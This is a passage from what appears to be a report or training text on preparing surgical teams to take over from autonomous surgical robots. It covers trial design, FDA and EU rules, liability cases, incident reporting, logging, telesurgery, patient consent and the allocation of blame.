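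Trainers can hide which failure will occur in a drill, when it will occur, and whether there will be one at all, though they cannot easily hide that it is a drill. Chen and colleagues included an ordinary take-off and an ordinary landing among their eight scenarios, and also gave the number task at other times so that it would not signal an approaching event. A surgical trainer could similarly stop some uneventful runs for routine questions, so that an interruption doesn't always mean a failure.

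Completely unannounced drills take staff away from patients at short notice, and people who feel tricked may be less willing to admit mistakes in the debriefing. Hospitals could reasonably teach the steps in announced drills first, then assess teams in drills whose date they know but whose content they don't. They could reserve occasional surprise drills for finding problems with equipment and staffing, such as a missing release tool at night.

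### The trial that would answer the question

The missing trial should randomly assign whole teams to three groups. One group would supervise a simulated robot that always worked correctly. Another would practise takeovers from announced failures that repeated in a fixed order. The third would practise the same takeovers, but with unpredictable, varied failures and many uneventful runs. All three would have the same number of simulator hours and the same instructions about the robot, so that extra time or familiarity could not explain a difference between them. Each surgeon should belong to only one team.

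The test would take place a week after training and again about six months later, with different scenarios each time. The robot would clip and cut in a realistic model, and most runs would be uneventful. The failures should include the wrong tube, the early cut and the frozen picture, in versions nobody had practised, and one new kind of failure. The test needs several scenarios because results can depend heavily on which failures are chosen. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study of a mobile robot, the scenario explained about three times as much of the variation in when people intervened as their expertise did.

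The main outcome should be the share of failures that the team stopped before the robot did something irreversible. Researchers should also record takeover times, tissue damage, unnecessary takeovers, and how each team's confidence compared with its performance.

The people scoring the videos should not know which training a team received or whether they are watching its first or second test. The researchers should finalize the scoring list before anyone starts, to avoid the problem in the lung-surgery study.

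Such a trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones, but not impossibly large. Suppose teams without takeover training stopped 40% of failures, roughly the share of wrong suggestions that surgeons rejected in the experiment with still images, and training raised this to 70%. With one failure per team, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 40 teams in each group. If each team faced three failures, and results within a team were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the number needed would be

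40 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) / 3 ≈ 22 teams per group.

Three groups would therefore need about 66 teams, compared with six in the largest of the team studies above. The lung-surgery researchers estimated that three teams could complete two-hour sessions in a day. At that rate, one training session and two tests for each team would occupy a simulator for 66 days, though several hospitals could split those days between them. Detecting a smaller difference between the two kinds of takeover training would require more teams.

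Researchers could test whether simulation prepares teams for autonomy failures before there is a commercial robot that operates on soft tissue by itself. A hidden surgeon could stand in for the autonomous system, provided the researchers first checked that participants could not tell the difference. Orthopaedic studies could start even sooner, because hospitals already have level 3 bone-milling robots. Researchers could shift the cutting plan for an artificial bone by a few millimetres and measure how much the robot removed before the surgeon stopped it.

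A trial like this would still measure performance only in a simulator. If the training worked there, hospitals could introduce it at different times, in random order, and use the robots' logs and operating-room video to compare how surgeons handled real stops and takeovers before and after training. It would take years to record enough injuries to draw conclusions about harm, but hospitals could find out much sooner whether trained surgeons stopped the robot earlier.

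## Legal duties and liability

Most of the legal duties of a surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot come from general law on negligence and product safety that long predates such robots. No American rule appears to require surgeons to train in taking over from one. The EU has adopted a rule that comes close to requiring this, but has postponed it for medical devices until August 2028.

### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

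On 24 September 2026, the FDA's news page, *CDRH New* (2026), listed a draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, which sets out what the agency wants to see when a manufacturer applies to sell one. According to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, the 50-page draft includes criteria for training, labelling, cybersecurity, latency, instrument control and clinical data. Because these criteria concern the manufacturer's application, they don't oblige hospitals to hold refresher training or surgeons to attend it.

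The FDA's draft also leaves out the robots that most need takeover training. It covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision, but not autonomous robots or those with a console outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by the insurer Medmarc. The FDA notes that some of the advice may still be relevant to the excluded robots.

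AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, asked the FDA on 23 November to make its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups also want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. One commenter, the Cure Coalition, asked for standards on when testing without animals is good enough, according to *Cure Coalition Urges FDA to Define Validation and Equivalency Standards* (Struck, 2026).

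Targeted News Service reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked the FDA to clarify what it expects on cybersecurity and training. If manufacturers are unsure what training the FDA expects, a hospital shouldn't assume that an authorised robot comes with an adequate training course.

Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even the final guidance would contain only recommendations, and a manufacturer could meet the binding US legal requirements in another way.

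| Rule or document | Binding? | Relevance to training and intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions attached to a robot's authorisation | Yes, on the manufacturer | Can include a training programme |
| Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes, on the manufacturer | Applications for connected devices must include a plan for handling security weaknesses |
| FDA reporting rules | Yes, on manufacturers and hospitals | Staff must recognise which events to report |
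| September 2026 draft guidance | No | Covers training, labelling and cybersecurity in applications |
| FDA talks, workshops and discussion papers | No | Indicate what the agency may ask for later |
| A hospital's own policy | Not as law | A patient's lawyer can use a breach as evidence of carelessness |

The first row matters most for training. The 2024 authorisation of MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery, requires a device-specific training programme for users and facilities, according to Innolitics' *DEN230025*, a copy of FDA data. MIRA is a level 0 robot, so there is no reason for that programme to cover takeover. But the FDA could use the same kind of condition to require takeover training for a level 2 robot.

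FDA staff are evidently aware of the problem. A deputy director in the agency's surgical devices office, Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, listed six risks of autonomy in August:

- The machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- The patient may come to harm, for example through uncontrolled bleeding.
- Users may reject the machine's correct actions.
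- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions.
- Clinicians may defer to it when it is wrong.
- They may lose track of the state of the patient or the device.

Agler's suggested mitigations are all ways of testing the device, from bench and animal studies to human factors testing, which examines how people use it. They do not include user training. That is reasonable for the first risk, but the last two risks depend partly on the surgeon.

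On 2 and 3 December, the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The aim, according to its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), was to learn from users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists the planned topics as terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems. A workshop creates no legal duties, but the discussion of terminology matters in practice because a training rule for "autonomous" robots would need an agreed definition.

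The FDA has also raised the possibility of a "competency assessment" for devices, modelled loosely on physician training. It would set stricter expectations for devices that act more independently or affect more serious decisions, according to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper on generative AI. Yang and colleagues had a similar idea in 2017, noting that the FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and that a level 5 robot would be a device that practises medicine. Under this division, the FDA authorises robots at the lower levels, while hospitals decide which surgeons are fit to supervise them.

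Software updates make it harder for hospitals to approve surgeons to use these robots, because a hospital that approved a surgeon for one version may have to decide again after an update. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons argues in a white paper that regulators designed the current device classes for products with fixed functions (SAGES, 2025).

### What the EU requires of supervisors

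The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. Its coverage does not depend on a robot's level of autonomy. A bone-milling robot that only follows rules written by programmers probably falls outside the Act, even at level 3, while a level 1 robot that uses machine learning to guide the surgeon's hand could fall within it. The Act classes an AI system in a medical device as "high-risk" if device law requires an independent body to assess the device, as it normally would for a surgical robot.

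As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A robot that left its supervisor only half a second to prevent an irreversible cut would arguably fail to meet these requirements, even if it had a working stop button.

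Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the robot, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The requirement for authority is easy to overlook. For example, a bedside assistant who has learned to spot a wrong clip but needs permission to press stop lacks the necessary authority.

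| AI Act duty | Who must act | Start date for medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Manufacturers and hospitals, in the 2024 wording | 2 February 2025 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Competent and trained supervisors (Article 26) | Hospital | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2026 or 2027, depending on the reading |
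| Keeping the system's logs (Article 26) | Hospital | As above |

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to the later date for AI in regulated products. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Hospitals and manufacturers may therefore argue over whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change.

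Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI and understand its risks. The 2024 wording required a hospital to take measures to ensure, to the best of its ability, that its staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have replaced this with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. Parliament and the member states changed the proposal before adopting it, so a course should quote Article 4 from the current consolidated text, not from a summary of the proposal. The difference is probably small for surgeons, because general AI training would not prepare them to stop a robot from clipping the wrong tube.

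The EU Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider users' knowledge and training when they reduce the risk of errors, and to state in the instructions any special training that users need. A hospital can therefore ask a manufacturer now what takeover training its instructions require, and an answer of "none" is worth recording.

### Surgeons and hospitals

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally must prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. Nobody has settled what that standard is for supervising an autonomous robot, and most of the expert witnesses a court could call have used only level 0 robots.

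Inexperience is a poor defence to a negligence claim. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor must meet the standard of the post they hold. By that reasoning, a surgeon who agrees to supervise a robot cannot expect leniency for never having practised taking over from it.

Common practice is a better defence. In the study by Morais and colleagues, surgeons accepted most of the wrong suggestions, so a surgeon who followed a robot's mistake could argue that most competent colleagues would have done the same. But a court can find a whole profession careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

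Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed a hospital's own duties: to maintain safe premises and equipment, choose and keep competent doctors, oversee patient care, and adopt adequate rules. Choosing competent doctors includes credentialing, the process of deciding which surgeons may perform which operations. A certificate for the da Vinci is little evidence that a surgeon can supervise a level 2 robot, and a hospital that accepted it as sufficient would have trouble defending its decision.

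In 2018, an inquest in Newcastle upon Tyne examined the death of a patient after a heart valve repair with a level 0 robot in 2015. The surgeon had not had one-to-one training on the robot, and two visiting experts left before the operation ended. The coroner concluded that the patient died partly because the team had used a robot. An inquest does not decide liability, but a patient's lawyer would look for such gaps in training and staffing.

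### Manufacturers

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. The leading American case on surgical robots, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), concerned warnings. The operation was the surgeon's first unsupervised prostate removal with a da Vinci robot. The patient was obese, although the manufacturer, Intuitive, advised against operating on such patients, and he suffered serious complications. A jury found in favour of Intuitive, but the Washington Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. Warning the surgeon was not enough, since the hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it.

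The decision rests on Washington's product liability statute, so courts in other states need not follow it. Its reasoning still applies well to autonomous robots, because only the hospital can organise a refresher for a whole team. A hospital that has received a warning will also find it hard to claim it didn't know about the risk. For example, if a manufacturer writes that an update has made the robot less reliable when the duct and artery cross, someone has to revise the training course to reflect that.

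In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly* (2022), a drug case, the same court held that a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor need not also warn the patient, even if it advertises to the public. Expert evidence is often decisive. In *Moore v. Intuitive Surgical* (2021), a federal appeals court revived a patient's claim because the trial judge had wrongly excluded a medical expert. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a da Vinci displayed error messages and stopped working during the operation, but the patient lost because he had no expert to connect a defect with his injury.

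No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by an autonomous robot in soft tissue. The closest decision came from Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2006 and concerned a hip replacement in which Robodoc, a forerunner of the TSolution One, had milled the bone. The patient had suffered nerve damage. The court did not regard using the new robot as negligent in itself. The patient lost because the surgeons had warned about nerve damage, though they had not properly explained the uncertainty of a new method.

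American courts have been cautious about requiring manufacturers to train doctors, but a company that chooses to train them can be liable for doing so carelessly. Liability also depends on how the FDA authorised the robot. Agler warned that adding autonomy could move a moderate-risk device into the class that needs premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), that approval blocks state-law claims that would impose requirements beyond the FDA's. A patient could then sue mainly for breaches of the federal requirements. In *Glennen v. Allergan* (2016), which concerned a gastric band, a California court rejected a claim of inadequate physician training for this reason. So if the FDA grants an autonomous robot premarket approval without requiring takeover training, injured patients may find it harder to argue that the manufacturer should have provided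 it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Robots that hospitals already own stay under the 1985 directive, but a later update may bring a robot under the new rules if it substantially modifies the robot. Each country implements the directive through its own law.

As under the old rules, a patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Four changes matter for surgical robots:

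- **Software.** The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that it introduces through an update.
- **Learning and security.** Courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to learn after sale, and its compliance with relevant cybersecurity requirements.
- **Disclosure.** Once a patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
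- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the patient shows that it is likely.

The last two matter because a patient has no other way to learn why a neural network chose one duct over another. A manufacturer can still rebut the presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so an instruction to "supervise at all times" would not excuse the manufacturer of a robot that nobody could stop in time.

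The directive does not cover negligence claims against surgeons or hospitals. The Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025, so those claims remain under national law.

### A worked example: stopping three seconds late

Suppose a level 2 robot is clipping and cutting during a gallbladder removal. It mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct and spends 90 seconds placing three clips on it. It then brings in the scissors and cuts the duct two seconds later. The surgeon presses pause three seconds after the cut. The patient needs major repair surgery. The hospital's policy required refresher training in taking over from the robot every six months, but managers had cancelled the last session to free an operating room.

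Liability depends largely on when the mistake became recognisable. If that was only when the scissors moved, the surgeon had two seconds to intervene but took five. The illustrative response times for takeovers are 1.3 seconds for a prepared surgeon and 2.1 for an unprepared one, so training could have enabled the surgeon to intervene in time. If the wrong duct was recognisable when the first clip closed, the surgeon had about a minute to act, and the last three seconds hardly matter.

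The patient's best argument against the surgeon is therefore that a competent surgeon would have confirmed the anatomy before starting the robot and paused it when the first clip went to the wrong place. The surgeon could reply that the anatomy was misleading, that the robot gave no alarm, and that other surgeons would have been fooled too. This defence is much weaker if the surgeon skipped the standard anatomy check, and stronger if the surgeon identified the correct duct at the start and the robot then went to a different one.

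The hospital clearly broke its own policy, but the patient must also prove that the refresher would probably have prevented the injury. In most civil courts, that means a probability above 50%. If *u* is the chance that an untrained surgeon fails to stop the robot in time, *t* is the chance for a trained one, and training makes nobody worse, the share of untrained surgeons' failures that training would have prevented is

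(*u* − *t*) / *u*.

If training cut the failure rate from 60% to 30%, it would have prevented exactly 50% of failures, and the patient would narrowly lose on that evidence alone. The patient's lawyer might instead cite the life-support experiment with engineering students. For the first fault without an alarm, the miss rate was 80% without practice and 18% with it, which gives a share of 78%. The hospital's lawyer would point to the second such fault, where practice made little difference and the share is only 18%. That comparison would be more apt if the surgeon had already seen this robot fail. Neither comparison comes from surgery, and a court might well reject both. Nobody has published a trial of takeover training, so a hospital that skips it can argue that causation is unproven, though a good trial might remove that argument.

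Some American states also compensate patients for a lost chance below 50%. Washington did so in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), after a late diagnosis reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The content of the refresher matters in every jurisdiction, because one that covered only emergency undocking would not have helped anyone recognise the wrong duct.

The patient would argue that the manufacturer should have designed the robot to wait for permission before an irreversible cut. In many American states, the patient would have to show that this was a reasonable alternative design, which seems achievable because pausing before a cut requires no new technology. The manufacturer would respond that it sold the robot for use under supervision, that its instructions told surgeons to confirm the target, and that the surgeon had 90 seconds to object. It would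 have trouble arguing that a supervisor's slow reaction was unforeseeable, because Agler had listed automation bias and errors executed before a user can interrupt among the known risks. But if the instructions excluded this patient's anatomy, much of the responsibility would shift to whoever chose to use the robot.

| Party | Evidence for the claim | Evidence for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Video in which the wrong duct is recognisable during clipping; no record of an anatomy check | Video of misleading anatomy; tests in which other surgeons miss the same mistake; written requests for training |
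| Hospital | The policy, the cancelled booking, and any interval the manufacturer recommended | A recent test in which the surgeon stopped a similar error; a refresher syllabus that did not cover recognition |
| Manufacturer | Logs of how the robot chose its target; earlier reports of the same error; a workable design that waits for permission | Logs of the surgeon confirming the wrong target; a clear warning about this anatomy; tests in which typical users stopped the robot in time |

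Expert witnesses who know that the patient was injured will find the mistake easier to see than the surgeon did. It would be fairer to show them the clipping video among several uneventful ones, stopped before the cut, and ask when they would have paused.

On these facts, the manufacturer has the most to explain, because it let the robot make an irreversible cut two seconds after the scissors began to move. The surgeon's legal position depends almost entirely on the clipping video. The hospital's conduct is the hardest to excuse, although it may have the best defence on causation.

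Suppose a court set damages at $1 million and assigned 50% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the surgeon. In some American states, each would pay only its share. In others, the patient could collect the full amount from one of them, which could then recover the others' shares from them. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective robot cannot pay the patient less because the surgeon was slow to intervene, although it may seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital under national law. If the hospital employs the surgeon, the hospital or its insurer will usually pay the surgeon's share.

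### Reporting an incident

American hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to it. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if they don't know the manufacturer. The deadline runs from when medical staff learn of the event, so a surgeon who waits two weeks to report it can put the hospital in breach. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm.

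The bile duct injury in the example would count as serious because the patient needed surgery to prevent permanent damage. The hospital would have to report it even if everyone blamed the surgeon, because the rules count user error as one way a device can contribute to harm. Surgeons often worry that a report will be used against them. Federal law generally keeps a hospital's report out of private lawsuits unless the person who made it knew it was false, though a patient can still obtain the underlying records.

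If the surgeon had stopped the robot before the cut, the hospital would have had no federal duty to report. It should still report voluntarily, since a successful takeover is one of the few ways to learn about a robot's wrong decisions before they injure someone. Once told, the manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health and two days for a serious threat to public health. Hospitals' duties vary by country; Germany, for example, requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents. For medical devices, the AI Act adds a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights, so a wrong cut would be reported through the ordinary device system. If a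 cyberattack causes a significant incident, the EU's NIS2 directive requires the hospitals it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

### Keeping the logs

In the example, the case could depend on three seconds, so the records must be accurate to a fraction of a second. If the robot's clock and the video recorder's clock differed by four seconds, nobody could tell from the records whether the surgeon stopped before or after the cut. Clinical engineers should synchronise the clocks routinely and, after an incident, record any difference before anyone resets them.

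The hospital needs to keep more than the error log:

- the full endoscope video, including the minutes before the robot started
- the robot's chosen targets and commands, and the surgeon's pedal and hand-control inputs
- the software version, including the version of any learned model
- any audio or video of the room
- the training and credentialing records of everyone present

The software version is the easiest to lose, because a routine update may replace the model that made the mistake. The hospital should immediately ask the manufacturer in writing to keep a working copy of that version.

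From 2028, Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is far too short for litigation, because the new product liability directive gives a patient three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, generally up to 10 years after the product went on the market. American hospitals must keep files on reportable events for two years, but must preserve relevant evidence for longer if they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party destroys electronic records on purpose, a US federal judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to that party. A sensible rule is to suspend all routine deletion after any injury or unexplained takeover until a lawyer agrees to resume it. The purchase contract should also give the hospital access to the robot's logs, because a manufacturer may be slow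 to hand over evidence against itself.

### Telesurgery across borders

In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a level 0 robot. The operation succeeded, so no court had to decide which country's law applied. A similar operation today would raise separate questions about licensing, liability and the robot itself.

American states generally treat medicine as practised where the patient is, so a surgeon in Ohio needs permission to practise in Texas before operating remotely on a patient there. Within the EU, by contrast, the directive on cross-border healthcare treats telemedicine as provided in the country where the provider is established. In a 2025 case about dental aligners, the EU Court of Justice limited this rule to the part of the treatment that takes place entirely at a distance. A remote surgeon in France and a bedside team in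 Italy might therefore work under different professional rules during the same operation, though nobody appears to have tested this for surgery.

For compensation claims outside a contract, EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which in telesurgery is usually where the patient was during the operation. A contract with the patient may make another country's law apply. The surgeon's insurance may exclude operations on patients abroad, so the surgeon should get written confirmation of cover before the first one.

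If the connection fails, the network operator could also be sued, though its contract probably limits what it must pay. The EU's new liability directive does not treat internet access as part of the product. But according to its preamble, a product could be defective if it does not stay safe when it loses its connection. A telesurgery robot that kept cutting while the surgeon's video was frozen would be an obvious candidate.

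The hospitals should put in writing their plan for a failed link, who reports an incident in each country, and who keeps which logs. The local surgeon should know these terms. A surgeon who has agreed to stand by and finish the operation has probably accepted a duty of care to the patient, even if the remote surgeon is leading.

### What a surgeon should be able to state

A hospital's lawyer should adapt the legal module to the country and the robot. Afterwards, without notes, a surgeon should be able to state:

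1. which tasks the robot's authorisation and instructions allow it to perform, and which patients they exclude
2. which training the law, the manufacturer and the hospital each require, and when their own was last up to date
3. that the robot's authorisation does not establish their competence to supervise it, and that being new to the robot is not a defence
4. who in the room has the authority to stop the robot, including people who do not need the surgeon's permission
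5. which events they must tell the hospital about the same day, including injuries they believe were their own fault
6. what nobody may delete, restart or update after an incident until the technical team has copied the records
7. for telesurgery, where they hold a licence, whose law probably applies to an injury, and whether their insurance covers the operation

An instructor can test most of this with the example of the late stop. The surgeon should be able to name the evidence that would help or hurt their case and say which of that evidence the hospital would still have a year later.

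## Consent, blame and the duty to intervene

A court can decide who pays for an injury without deciding whether the surgeon was honest with the patient or whether colleagues treated the surgeon fairly. A class can debate those questions using the invented cases below. Each involves a level 2 robot that clips and cuts during a gallbladder removal.

### What to tell the patient

*A patient asks, "Will you be doing the operation?" The robot will place the clips and make the cuts. The surgeon has supervised it 40 times and has never had to take over.*

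A plain "yes" would mislead the patient, who may already misunderstand what surgical robots do. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) reports a survey of 116 US patients, 69% of whom thought a robot could perform most or all of an operation. Spine robots mainly help the surgeon plan and align screws. Of 15 patients who had already had robotic surgery, three weren't sure whether the surgeon had used a robot.

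Patients have a right to decide who or what operates on them, and most seem to want a lot of information before deciding. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 US patients about robots that perform some steps themselves. Of these patients, 56% were willing to have such an operation, but only 14% were willing to let the robot control decisions that could leave them disabled. Patients wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot (98%), how experienced the team was (86%) and how the surgeon would fix a robot failure (74%). Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement a surgeon should also disclose.

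The worry about overload is also reasonable. More than half of these patients wanted to hear about 16 of the 18 topics on the researchers' list. Covering those topics at two minutes each would take over half an hour, before any discussion of the ordinary risks of surgery. Patients also gave up nothing by choosing more topics, and people who agree to an interview of up to an hour may want more detail than most. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on diagnostic AI in English law, Berz (2026) compares AI to a drug. Patients needn't understand how it works, but should know when it plays a meaningful part in their care. Too much detail about a model's design or error margins may make the decision harder.

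Overload is a good reason to leave out the neural networks, but a poor one to leave out who does the cutting. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, want surgeons to explain the division of labour, how they can override the AI, their own training with it, and the alternatives. The surgeon in this case could cover all of that in under a minute:

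"The robot will place the clips and cut while I watch, and I can stop it. I've supervised it 40 times and never had to take over. I practised taking over 12 times in a simulator this spring and stopped the robot in time in 10 of them. If it goes wrong, I'll finish by hand, perhaps through a larger cut. I can also do the whole operation by hand if you prefer."

Whether the surgeon should tell the patient about the two failures in the simulator is debatable. *In the Hands of a Robot* (Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2023) reports that some authors recommend disclosing a surgeon's experience with conventional robots, but that this is not mandatory. The simulator record is more informative about takeovers than the 40 operations, in which the surgeon only watched. But a patient could easily mistake "10 out of 12" for a one-in-six chance of injury. If the robot went wrong in one operation in 500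 and the surgeon missed one failure in six, about one patient in 3,000 would have a failure that nobody stopped in time. That figure is more useful, but calculating it requires the robot's failure rate. If nobody knows that rate, the surgeon should tell the patient so.

The fallback plan needs to name the person who will carry it out. Some patients in Wu's study feared that surgeons who relied on robots would be unable to finish an operation without one, and many console surgeons rarely operate without a robot. All 50 patients expected the surgeon to be in the room, so a surgeon who will be in another city has to tell the patient that.

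### Blaming the surgeon for an error few could catch

*The robot has clipped the duct correctly. Its scissors suddenly swing to the artery and close 0.8 seconds later. The surgeon presses stop after 1.3 seconds. The patient bleeds heavily and needs open surgery.*

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

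One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. A regulator that approved a surgical robot on the assumption that the surgeon would always step in could put surgeons in the same position.

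An operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may still have done something wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, and the safety driver was looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Someone can think the driver was careless and still find that division of blame unfair.

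Survey evidence on whether the public would treat surgeons this way is mixed. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom et al., 2022) asked 2,191 people who was most responsible for harm in five imagined operations. When the robot made every decision, 33.4% chose the surgeon, 36.7% the manufacturer and 23.3% the hospital. When a supervised robot misplaced a spinal screw even though the surgeon had programmed it correctly, 63.4% blamed the manufacturer. This second scenario is closer to the scissors case, and the result suggests that people excuse a supervisor when they know the robot departed from a good plan. However, respondents could name only one party, and the scenario did not mention how long the surgeon had to react.

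The main reply to Elish is that a patient needs somebody to answer for what happened, and the surgeon had authority over the operation. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that a person can be answerable without being to blame. If you borrow a friend's car and a stranger hits it while it is parked, you have done nothing wrong, but you still owe your friend an explanation and help with the police report. In other cases, you might owe an apology, a remedy or a change in what you do next. Patients seem to want this from doctors. One patient quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study agreed, but noted that they don't control how the AI works.

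In the scissors case, it would be unfair to blame the surgeon for stopping too late. A well-prepared surgeon takes 1.3 seconds to respond, so a stop button gives nobody meaningful control over an event that lasts 0.8 seconds. The surgeon still has to control the bleeding, explain what happened, and refuse to use that function again until someone has found the cause. The surgeon might deserve blame for an earlier choice, though, if they knew that the robot could cut with less than a second's warning and still used it beside an artery, taking that risk on the patient's behalf.

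If the warning were longer, the surgeon would bear more of the blame, or the hospital would if it had cancelled the training, as in the example of the late stop.

The reply to Elish seems right, but it is easy to abuse. If only the surgeon faces the patient, being answerable will soon mean being blamed. Vallor and Vierkant themselves worry that the people who build autonomous systems are rarely exposed to the people those systems harm. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes a proposal by Lang and colleagues that developers and clinicians share the duty to answer. In surgery, the manufacturer would then have to explain to the patient why its robot could cut an artery without waiting for permission.

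### Overriding a robot with a better record

*In trials, the robot has chosen the wrong structure less often than the average surgeon. It is now moving to clip something the surgeon believes is the main bile duct.*

For soft-tissue surgery, this robot is still hypothetical. In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) found no studies of how a robot's autonomy affected patients' outcomes. The gallbladder robot has since succeeded eight times, all on pig organs.

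If such a robot existed, a surgeon who overrode it on a hunch could easily make things worse. Surgeons also misread anatomy. Hashimoto and colleagues cite research from 2003 that traced bile duct injuries to surgeons' visual errors. Suppose the robot picks the wrong structure once in 500 operations, and a surgeon judging from the screen does so once in 50. If their errors are independent, the robot will be right in about 91% of their disagreements.

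The argument from professional judgement is that an AI's good average results don't settle what to do for one patient. Berz points out that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and that better results overall can hide worse ones for patients unlike those in the training data. Doctors also have to give reasons. When two doctors disagree, each can explain their thinking and perhaps find the other's mistake. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports the view that an algorithm cannot adequately do this, and a suggestion that physicians be trained to handle such disagreements.

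The surgeon may also have information that the robot lacks. An old infection may have scarred the tissue and pulled the duct out of place, or a clip may have slipped a minute earlier. The patient may have refused blood transfusions, which would make a slower approach with less risk of bleeding worth the extra time. This is the strongest argument for overriding the robot, because the robot's record doesn't reflect such facts.

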